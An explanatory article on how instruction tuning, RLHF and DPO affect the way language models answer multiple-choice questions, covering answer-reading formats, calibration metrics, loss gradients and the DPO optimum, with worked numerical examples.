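# How Instruction Tuning, RLHF and DPO Shape Language Models' Answers to Multiple-Choice Questions

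## Multiple-choice tasks and how a model's answer is read

Researchers often test large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, with multiple-choice questions. A model's raw output is a long list of probabilities for what text comes next, so researchers must decide which of those probabilities, or which of the words the model goes on to write, count as its choice. Developers train a model in several stages, with methods such as instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO). A stage can change the written words and the probabilities by different amounts, so any finding about how training affects a model's choices depends partly on how the researcher read those choices.

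### Tokens, logits and base models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. For any text it receives, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier continuation. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p* by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum:

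*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. To write a reply, the software picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

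A base model has learned only to predict the next token, from trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. When given a question, it continues the text with whatever is likely to come next, which is not always an answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models completed an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which started from the same base model and was trained further as an assistant,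 gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. The contrast is not always this sharp, and Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, notes that newer base models are becoming more flexible.

Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and a post-trained model is one that has had any of it. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to instructions. Preference training, through RLHF or DPO, comes next and uses judgements of which of two responses is better. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and gives the reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes SFT, DPO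 and RLVR in that order. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. Recipes vary; DeepSeek R1 went through SFT again after a long run of reinforcement learning and then had a second run of reinforcement learning, and Verma usually skips preference training where a program can check the result. Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from each stage, so outsiders can measure what that stage changed.

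### What the model has to choose between

The best-known set of questions with an answer key is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Blind guessing scores 25%. Leading models have little room left to improve on it. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark records, lists GPT-3 at 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-5.2 at 92.4% in early 2026. LLM Stats, a similar site, listed MMLU scores for 100 models in June 2026, and the best open model came fifth with 90.6%. Lambert observes that as scores on a test approach 100%, the questions models still miss are the hardest ones and, in many cases, ones with a wrong answer in the key. MMLU is therefore a poor way to rank the strongest models of 2026, but it still separates smaller and older ones. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured 15 base models for *OLMES*,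 a proposed standard for running such tests, and found MMLU scores from 31.1% to 79.8%.

Other choices have no right answer. A researcher may offer the model $50 for certain or a coin flip for $120, two laptops that differ in price and battery life, or two tasks, one of which it must do. The researcher can still detect a few errors, such as taking a lottery that pays less in every outcome, but mostly checks whether the choice stays the same after a change that should not matter, like swapping the order of the options, or compares it with what people chose.

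Opinion questionnaires are survey items written for people, often with options that run from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The natural comparison is with the spread of human answers, so a model that always gives the most popular answer can still match the population poorly. Accuracy and calibration (the agreement between confidence and accuracy) both require an answer key, so they have no meaning for opinions and very little for lotteries.

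### Lettered and cloze formats

Gu and colleagues illustrate the two main formats with a school science question about the Earth's core. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options and stops where the letter should go:

```
Question: What is the Earth's core mostly made of?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

The researcher then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The cloze format lists no options. The researcher puts each candidate into the answer slot in turn, and the model scores it as a piece of text:

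```
Question: What is the Earth's core mostly made of?
Answer: iron
```

Researchers run the same prompt again with "basalt", "magma" and "quartz", and count the candidate with the best score as the model's answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. An answer of five tokens with 50% for each has a probability of about 3%, so a single-token answer at 10% scores higher. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities reverses the result (−0.69 against −2.30). Other researchers divide the sum of the logarithms by the number of characters, or compare the answer's probability with its probability without the question, which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase. Gu and colleagues found that the best correction differed between tests.

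The format can matter more than the choice of model. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models through eight tests in both formats, with no worked examples in the prompt. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze scoring. Lee and colleagues suggest that continuing a scene resembles what a model does in pretraining, while many exam questions only make sense alongside their options. Adding worked examples narrowed the gaps, but even ten examples often didn't close them.

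A model also has to learn to answer with a letter. Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter base model, OLMo-7B-0424, during pretraining. Its lettered answers on MMLU were no better than guessing until about 400 billion tokens, although cloze scoring already showed that it had learned something. Fully pretrained base models can do much better with letters than with cloze scoring. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on a set of hard school science questions with letters and 69.0% with cloze. Low lettered accuracy in a weak base model may therefore reflect difficulty with the format rather than missing knowledge, and a rise after fine-tuning may only mean that the model has learned the format.

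In cloze scoring, the prompt never contains the other options, so "none of the above" makes no sense as a candidate. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, the order of the options cannot affect the result. Cloze scoring therefore cannot detect selection bias, a tendency to pick an option for its letter or position, which can appear only when the prompt lists the options.

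Some evaluations use different formats for different types of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical common sense in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and written replies for instruction-tuned models. This sensibly lets each model do its best, but the scores are a poor measure of the effect of training, because the gap between a base model and its tuned version also reflects the change in format.

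### Reading a lettered answer

First-token reading compares the probabilities the model gives to each option letter as the first token of its reply, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. It needs only one run of the model, involves no random sampling, and gives a probability for every option. Gu and colleagues warn that most vocabularies have separate tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space. A researcher who looks up the wrong token will miss almost all the probability the model gives to that letter.

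The four letters never hold all of the probability, since some always goes to other tokens. To get numbers that behave like a confidence in each option, researchers rescale. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, define the confidence in an option as the probability of its letter divided by the total for all the letters:

confidence in B = *p*(B) / [*p*(A) + *p*(B) + *p*(C) + *p*(D)]

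If the prompt about the Earth's core ends by asking for a single letter, the model might give the answer letters a combined 90% of the probability. Without that request, it might put nearly all of the probability on words that start a sentence, such as "The".

| Next token | With the request | Without the request | Rescaled, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.04% | 4.4% |
| B | 72% | 0.72% | 80.0% |
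| C | 12% | 0.12% | 13.3% |
| D | 2% | 0.02% | 2.2% |
| All other tokens | 10% | 99.1% | none |

The rescaled figures are identical because rescaling amounts to a softmax over the four letter logits alone, and the differences between those logits are the same in both cases. But without the request, fewer than one reply in a hundred would open with a letter, and the 80% applies only to those replies. A reply that begins with "The" may not give iron as its answer. A rescaled confidence is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the letters' total probability. Xiao and colleagues try to keep that total high by asking for only a single letter and, for Llama models, by adding a system message (a standing instruction placed before the question) that forbids any explanation.

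In text reading, the researcher lets the model write a reply and extracts its choice from the text. This is closer to what a user of an assistant receives, and it suits models that reason at length before they answer, because their first token begins the reasoning and doesn't indicate a choice. Extracting the choice can be difficult because a reply may give an option's content instead of its letter, weigh two options without settling on one, or decline to answer, so the researcher needs a rule for each case. A single reply also doesn't show how likely the model is to choose an option, so the researcher has to estimate that probability by sampling many replies to the same question and counting the choices. Text reading and first-token reading can give different answers, even for the same model and prompt.

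### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. For multiple-choice questions the confidence is usually the rescaled probability of the top letter. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the mismatch into one number. The researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Here is the sum for 100 invented answers:

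| Answers in group | Average confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 35 | 70% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 30 | 60% | 18 | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 20 | 40% | 10 | 50% | 10 points | 2 points |

The ECE is 12 points, or 0.12. Average confidence over all 100 answers is 71% and accuracy is 63%, a difference of only 8 points, because the underconfident group offsets part of the first group's overconfidence. The two gaps don't cancel in the ECE, but the ECE depends on how the researcher draws the groups, and small groups are noisy. With 20 answers, a 10-point gap could easily be chance.

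A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that puts 25% on every option of every question. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, its ECE is zero, but it does no better than guessing. They also use a classwise ECE, which compares the probability the model gives each letter with how often that letter is correct, instead of checking only the top choice. A model that consistently gives A too much probability can score passably on ordinary ECE but poorly on the classwise version.

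Temperature scaling is the standard correction for miscalibrated confidence. The researcher divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying the softmax, and chooses the *T* that best matches confidence to accuracy on a separate set of questions with known answers. A *T* above 1 flattens the probabilities and a *T* below 1 sharpens them. With *T* = 2, the 80% for iron in the example above falls to 55%, and the other three options rise to 13%, 23% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, so accuracy does too. The method is a simple remedy for the general overconfidence that Xiao and colleagues report after preference training, and they use it as the main baseline for their own method. Its weakness is that the same temperature applies to every answer. In the table of 100 answers, a temperature high enough to bring the 90% group down towards 70% would also lower the 40% group,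 where confidence was already too low.

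## Supervised fine-tuning and what its loss teaches about options

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a base model's next-token training on a much smaller set of texts, each consisting of a prompt and the response the developer wants. The loss is the same whether the response is a chosen option or free text. If the response to a multiple-choice question is "B", training raises the probability of "B" after that question, just as it would raise the probability of the first word of a requested poem. What the model learns about options therefore depends on how many of the training responses are choices, what form those choices take, and who decided they were right.

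SFT is also brief. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that SFT of the largest version of InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3 in 2022, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, about 740 times as much. Most of the knowledge behind such a model's answers must therefore come from pretraining.

### From a conversation to a loss

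The developer first puts every example into a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. For a lettered question, the template places the question and its options between markers that open and close the user's turn, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by the response. Researchers use the same layout for testing. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, join an instruction, a question with four options, a request for a single letter and the cue "Answer:", wrap this in the model's template, and read the logits at the last position. SFT trains the probabilities the model assigns after this layout, so a test that omits the template may misrepresent what SFT did.

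Training then lowers a number called the loss. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write out the usual version, known as cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(response token | prompt and earlier response tokens)

The sum runs over every response token in the data, and *N* is the number of those tokens. Developers normally mask the prompt, so its tokens are part of the model's input but add nothing to the loss. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a typical run, with 200,000 conversations in the chat template, packed into 31,402 sequences of 8,192 tokens, and a loss computed only on the assistant's responses. With the prompt masked, a model is trained to answer multiple-choice questions but not to write them.

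The loss is an average over tokens, so long responses count for more. An answer of one letter and an end marker has two tokens, while a page of explanation may have 400. If a quarter of the conversations had two-token answers and the rest had 400-token answers, the short answers would make up less than 0.2% of the tokens in the loss. Their influence can still be larger than that, because training barely changes the model on tokens it already predicts well.

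### The gradient on the option letters

The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small rise in each logit, and training moves the logits the other way. For a response that starts with the correct letter, the loss on that token is

−log *p*(correct) = −*z*(correct) + log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is *p* − 1 for the correct letter and *p* for every other token, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the correct answer is B. The table shows the result of one gradient step of size 1 applied directly to the logits.

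| Letter | Probability before | Gradient | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0.24 |
| B (correct) | 0.30 | −0.70 | +0.70 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.08 |

The loss on this question falls from 1.20 to 0.62. A's logit drops the most because A was the most probable wrong answer. A real training step is far smaller and changes the model's weights rather than the logits directly, so it also shifts the answers to other questions.

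A model can learn the lettered format through those shared shifts. The rule applies to the whole vocabulary, including words such as "The". If a model gives "The" 90% of the probability and the correct letter 0.7%, the gradients on their logits are +0.90 and −0.99. The correct letter varies from question to question, but "The" is always wrong, so the updates all shift probability from sentence openings to letters.

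A model learns the imbalance in an uneven answer key in the same way. Averaged over the training questions, the loss gradient for A's logit is the average probability the model gives to A minus the share of questions whose answer is A. If A were correct 40% of the time, a model could lower its loss by leaning towards A whenever it was unsure. With an evenly spread key, a general lean towards any letter raises the loss, so the training objective penalizes selection bias on questions like those in the data.

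### Why the loss favours calibrated answers

Take a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, in the sense that it gives all of them the same probabilities. A is right in 70% of them and B in 30%. If the model gives A a probability of *q* and B the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

The average gradient on A's logit is 0.7(*q* − 1) + 0.3*q*, which simplifies to *q* − 0.7. It is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the loss is lowest.

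| Probability of A | Average loss | Accuracy of the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 70% |
| 99% | 1.39 | 70% |

All three models in the table pick A every time and score the same, but the overconfident ones have a higher loss. When a model gives A a probability of 99%, its loss on each question whose answer is B is 4.6, and at 100% it would be infinite. The same reasoning works for any frequencies and any number of options.

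The loss also penalises uninformative predictions, which ECE can miss. Putting 25% on every option gives a loss of 1.39 on every question. A model that learns to tell questions where A is right from those where B is right can bring the loss towards zero while staying calibrated. SFT on labelled questions therefore favours both higher accuracy and calibrated probabilities on the questions the model still can't tell apart.

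### Where the argument breaks down

A derivation of this kind finds the optimum, the probabilities that minimize the average loss. It doesn't show that a run with a limited number of steps reaches them, or what happens on questions unlike those in the data. Chatterjee and colleagues provide some evidence that results depend on more than the optimum. They trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets, varying how much the prompt and response tokens counted in the loss. In principle, counting the prompt as well doesn't change the best response probabilities, as long as the model is flexible enough to fit both. Yet the standard setting never had the best average over five benchmarks, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% in relative terms. Some of that gain must be luck, since Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to measure it.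 But some differences were large, such as the rise in one 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 53.2 to 64.0.

Repeated passes over a few examples undermine the argument more directly. On the first pass, the model treats each question as one of many similar ones. After several passes it may recognise individual questions, and the correct answer to a recognised question is always the same letter. The loss on that question is then lowest when the model gives that letter a probability of 100%, and the gradient *p* − 1 keeps raising the letter's logit however confident the model already is. This confidence can carry over to new questions even when the model lacks the knowledge to justify it.

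Developers sometimes accept this risk knowingly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained for 16 passes over about 13,000 prompts. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass, but they continued because further passes raised both the human ratings and the scores from a model trained to predict those ratings. They chose their final SFT models by the predicted ratings instead of the loss. They did not measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, so this is only a warning sign. Chatterjee and colleagues made one pass over 150,000 examples, two over 52,000 and five over 1,000. If smaller datasets commonly get more passes, the problem should be worst for them.

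The other main failure comes from the source of the responses. The 70/30 result assumes that they come from an answer key. Without one, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the writer picks each option, whether or not those picks are correct. If the writer picks A for 95% of a group of questions and A is correct for only 70%, the model minimizes the loss by giving A a probability of 95%. The writer is now often another model. *Olmo 3* describes replacing responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Ordinary chat replies affect tone in a similar way, since a model trained on writers who rarely express doubt will rarely express it either, however likely its answers are to be correct.

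Worked solutions weaken the incentive even when there is an answer key. If a response contains a paragraph of reasoning followed by the letter, the loss on the letter depends on that reasoning as well as the question. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by then, so the model minimizes the loss by giving the letter a probability close to 100%. Such data don't directly train how the model spreads probability over the letters before it reasons, which is what first-token reading measures.

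### FLAN and the OPTIONS marker

Early instruction tuning relied heavily on data with answer keys. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) turned 62 existing datasets into instructions. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, such as a question asking whether one sentence follows from another, and capped each dataset at 30,000 examples so that none would dominate. They trained LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

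For questions with a fixed set of answers, earlier work compared the probabilities of, say, "yes" and "no" and took the higher one. This can misrepresent the model's answer, because agreement can be worded in many ways. If a model gives 20% to "yes", 40% to "certainly", "that's right" and other phrases of agreement, and 30% to "no", the comparison records a "no" even though agreement has 60% in total. Wei and colleagues therefore added the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers to the end of the prompt, so that the model could learn which wording to use.

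FLAN's format falls between the lettered and cloze formats. The prompt lists the options without letters, and the response is the full text of one of them. For a question about which season the Northern Hemisphere has when it tilts towards the Sun, the options are fall, winter, spring and summer, and the response is "summer". The gradient acts on the tokens where the options differ. If the options are "I was hunting for a new apartment" and "I was moving out of my apartment", the model makes its choice at the third word. This training teaches a model to answer at once, copy an option exactly and stay within the list. It doesn't teach the model to answer with a letter, and it gives no practice in rejecting every option, because the right answer is always on the list.

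To test FLAN on new kinds of task, Wei and colleagues grouped the datasets by type of task and excluded the whole group being tested from training. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, FLAN averaged 77.4%, compared with 57.6% for GPT-3 and 41.8% for FLAN's own base model.

That last gap, of more than 35 points, overstates what the model learned about the subject. Wei and colleagues tested the base model with the prompts written for GPT-3, because it couldn't handle FLAN's instructions, so the prompt format differed as well as the training. FLAN had also seen its format during training. OpenBookQA belonged to the reading comprehension group, and holding out that group still left other datasets with an OPTIONS list, including ARC, another set of four-option school science questions. They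 acknowledge that the grouping was partly subjective.

The gains disappeared on tasks that already resembled ordinary text. FLAN scored 56.4% on HellaSwag, and its base model scored 57.0%. Seven tasks involved common sense or working out what a pronoun refers to, and many of them were written as unfinished sentences. FLAN beat its base model on only three of the seven.

Instruction tuning improved results on unseen tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but made them worse for models of 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. Developers have since found ways to tune much smaller models, and Farajidizaji and Raina tested one with 0.8 billion parameters.

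### The InstructGPT demonstrations

OpenAI instead began by training the model on responses that about 40 contractors wrote to prompts, and did any preference training afterward. Some of the prompts came from customers, who rarely asked the model to choose between options. Ouyang and colleagues sorted a larger set of mostly customer prompts by use and found that 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and 11.2% for ideas. Only 3.5% were classification tasks and 2.6% were questions about supplied material, a category that also included a question with lettered options about the shape of the Earth.

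The SFT data were probably less open-ended than those figures suggest. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts. Some of these prompts gave an instruction and several worked examples, such as tweets labelled positive or negative, and Ouyang and colleagues turned each of these into several training examples. Half of the responses to contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. So the training data did include short answers from a fixed set, but not in a standard layout like FLAN's.

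Ouyang and colleagues also compared the two approaches on the same 175-billion-parameter base model. They trained one copy on 896,000 FLAN examples and another on roughly 13,000 of their own demonstrations. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred the FLAN version's response only about 30% of the time, so the demonstrations prepared the model much better for what customers wanted. The comparison provides little evidence about multiple-choice questions, because few customers asked them. For automatic tests with listed answers, they compared the average log-probability per token of each candidate, so those results don't show whether the demonstrations made the model better or worse at answering with a letter.

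A model fine-tuned on FLAN's mixture should answer a multiple-choice question by immediately giving one of the options. The answer keys would partly shape its confidence. A model fine-tuned on OpenAI's mixture should respond as a helpful contractor would, which might mean giving a letter, the text of an option or a sentence of explanation. Its confidence would reflect how consistently the contractors answered.

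### Multiple-choice questions in recent mixtures

Open SFT mixtures now combine both approaches, but few of their developers state how many multiple-choice questions they include. *DynamixSFT* (2025) lists the contents of two mixtures from the Tülu project. Tülu 2 has about 320,000 examples, of which 100,000 come from FLAN, half of them with written reasoning. Tülu 3 has about 930,000, of which 89,000 come from FLAN's successor, so the share fell from 31% to about 10%. The number of multiple-choice questions can't be worked out from these figures, because FLAN also contains translation and summarisation, and the other datasets may contain some questions with options.

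A quarter of the 200,000 conversations in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* are multiple-choice science questions from a dataset released by NVIDIA. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 2.1 million SFT examples for Olmo 3, including about 302,000 real chats and 228,000 examples of tool use. The breakdown is by dataset, though, and doesn't show how many questions list options.

Developers also choose their mixtures with tests in mind. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes building a separate mixture for each skill, keeping whatever gave the best scores on that skill, then combining the mixtures. The team removed training data that overlapped with its tests, which guards against memorised answers but leaves in any other examples that give the model practice with the test format.

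Some of this practice now takes place before SFT. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, describes adding to its training an NVIDIA dataset that contains multiple-choice questions with step-by-step solutions and general questions in the style of MMLU. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) says that NVIDIA also uses SFT-style data in pretraining, and that the data for the later SFT stage differ in using the chat template and focusing on agent tasks. In an experiment reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA added short-answer and multiple-choice questions about facts to the last 100 billion tokens of a pretraining run, and accuracy on a factual test rose from 40.2% to 50.2%. NVIDIA had converted that test to multiple choice, so some of the rise may come from familiarity with the format. Comparing a base model that has already had this kind of training with its SFT checkpoint will understate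 how much practice with multiple-choice questions changes a model.

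## RLHF and DPO and what their objectives predict for a choice

RLHF and DPO both train a model on judgements of which reply to a prompt is better. They use these judgements differently, but under the same assumptions they have the same mathematical optimum. At the settings developers commonly use, a model at that optimum makes far more one-sided choices than the people who judged the replies.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

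RLHF begins with an SFT model. The developer samples several replies to each prompt and asks people to compare them. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each reply a score, called its reward, that predicts those comparisons. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For replies A and B to the same prompt, with rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), it gives

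P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))] = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*)). This is a softmax over two rewards, so only their difference matters. Equal rewards mean a 50/50 split, and a difference of 0.85 means that 70% of raters prefer A. The reward model's loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice:

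loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

The reward model's loss is the same cross-entropy loss as in SFT, applied to a choice between two replies instead of among tokens. If 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B in a large set of similar pairs, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An ideal reward model therefore keeps the information that 30% disagreed.

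For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs, and overall the pairs outnumbered the prompts by roughly ten to one. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 whose last layer produced a single number instead of a logit for every token. It predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which the contractors agreed with one another. To save money, only one contractor judged most of the comparisons, so the data rarely showed how contractors' opinions divided on a particular pair, and the reward model had to infer this from similar pairs.

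### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

In the last step of RLHF, the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the model. Chasing reward alone would be risky, because the reward model is only accurate for replies like those it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. Writing *p*(*y*) for the probability that the model gives reply *y* and ref(*y*) for the reference model's probability, the quantity to maximise is

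average of *r*(*y*) − β × average of log[*p*(*y*) / ref(*y*)]

Both averages are over replies that the model itself generates. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to replies and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible *p* in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising

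average of { log[*p*(*y*) / ref(*y*)] − *r*(*y*)/β }

which is the same as the average of log{ *p*(*y*) / [ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)] }. The expression in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1 over all replies. Let *Z* be its sum. Dividing the expression by *Z* gives a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between *p* and that distribution, minus log *Z*. Nothing the model does can change *Z*, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore

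*p*(*y*) = ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Each reply's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is large, the factors are all close to 1 and the probabilities barely change, but when β is very small, almost all the probability goes to the reply with the highest reward.

### What preference training cost InstructGPT

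Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02 and ran PPO for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 customer prompts. Contractors liked the result, but scores fell on several public benchmarks, a loss the team called an alignment tax. To counter it, for every reply the model wrote during PPO, they also trained it on eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining data with the usual next-token loss. The finished InstructGPT was trained this way. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

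| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose a continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (does a passage support a claim?) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| SQuAD v2 (answer from a paragraph) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reason about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The largest drops were on SQuAD and DROP, where the model had to write an answer. On the two tasks with listed candidates, the PPO model scored about four points lower than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and 14 points higher on RTE, although RTE has only 277 questions. The table can't show exactly what PPO changed, because PPO started from a different SFT model than the one in the second column. PPO's starting model had made two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16, with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

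Increasing the penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining data. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default, with GPT-3 itself as the reference. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to replies to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly control the model's answers on reading tests that look very different from those prompts. Pretraining data cover a much wider range of text.

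### From RLHF to DPO

PPO requires a reward model, a reference model and a constant supply of fresh replies. Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model and the sampling by using the formula for the optimum in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = β log[*p*(*y*) / ref(*y*)] + β log *Z*

Any model can therefore be treated as the optimum for some reward, which can be read from how far its probabilities have moved from the reference. The difficulty is *Z*, a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log *Z* is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels:

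P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(β log[*p*(preferred) / ref(preferred)] − β log[*p*(rejected) / ref(rejected)])

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Training needs only a fixed set of pairs and the two models' probabilities for the responses in those pairs.

The gradient shows what a training step does. Call the expression inside σ the margin *m*. A step moves the model's weights in the direction

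β × σ(−*m*) × [gradient of log *p*(preferred) − gradient of log *p*(rejected)]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−*m*) weights this update by the probability that the model, treated as a reward model, assigns to the wrong ordering. That probability is 0.5 at the start, when the model and the reference are identical, and shrinks as the model learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

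With a small β, the weight shrinks slowly. At β = 0.1, the odds of the preferred reply against the rejected one can rise about 22,000-fold (a margin of 1) and the weight will still be 0.27. The loss also depends only on how the two replies compare, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability drops by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to replies outside the pair.

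The original comparison of DPO with PPO used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. These results helped make DPO popular but did not settle which method is better. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites several later studies in which DPO did worse than training with a reward model. None of the original tests used multiple-choice questions.

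### How 70% of raters become 99.98% of answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, 70% of raters prefer A to B, and the reference model gives each the same probability. The fitted difference in reward is log(7/3). Putting this into the optimum gives

odds of A against B = exp(log(7/3) / β) = (7/3)^(1/β)

At β = 1 the odds are 7 to 3, and the model chooses A 70% of the time, just as the raters do. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the exponent is 10 and the odds are about 4,784 to 1, so the model chooses A 99.98% of the time. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds would exceed a billion billion to one. These extreme odds come entirely from dividing the reward by a small β, since the example has no labelling errors and the reward model accounts for the 30% of raters who disagree.

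SFT on the same divided opinions has its optimum at a 70% probability of writing A. DPO uses a similar cross-entropy loss but raises that probability to 99.98%, because it fits σ(*m*), the predicted share of raters who prefer A, instead of the probability of writing A. At the optimum, σ(*m*) is 70%, which requires a margin *m* of 0.85. When β is 0.1, the log-odds of A must rise by 8.5 to produce that margin.

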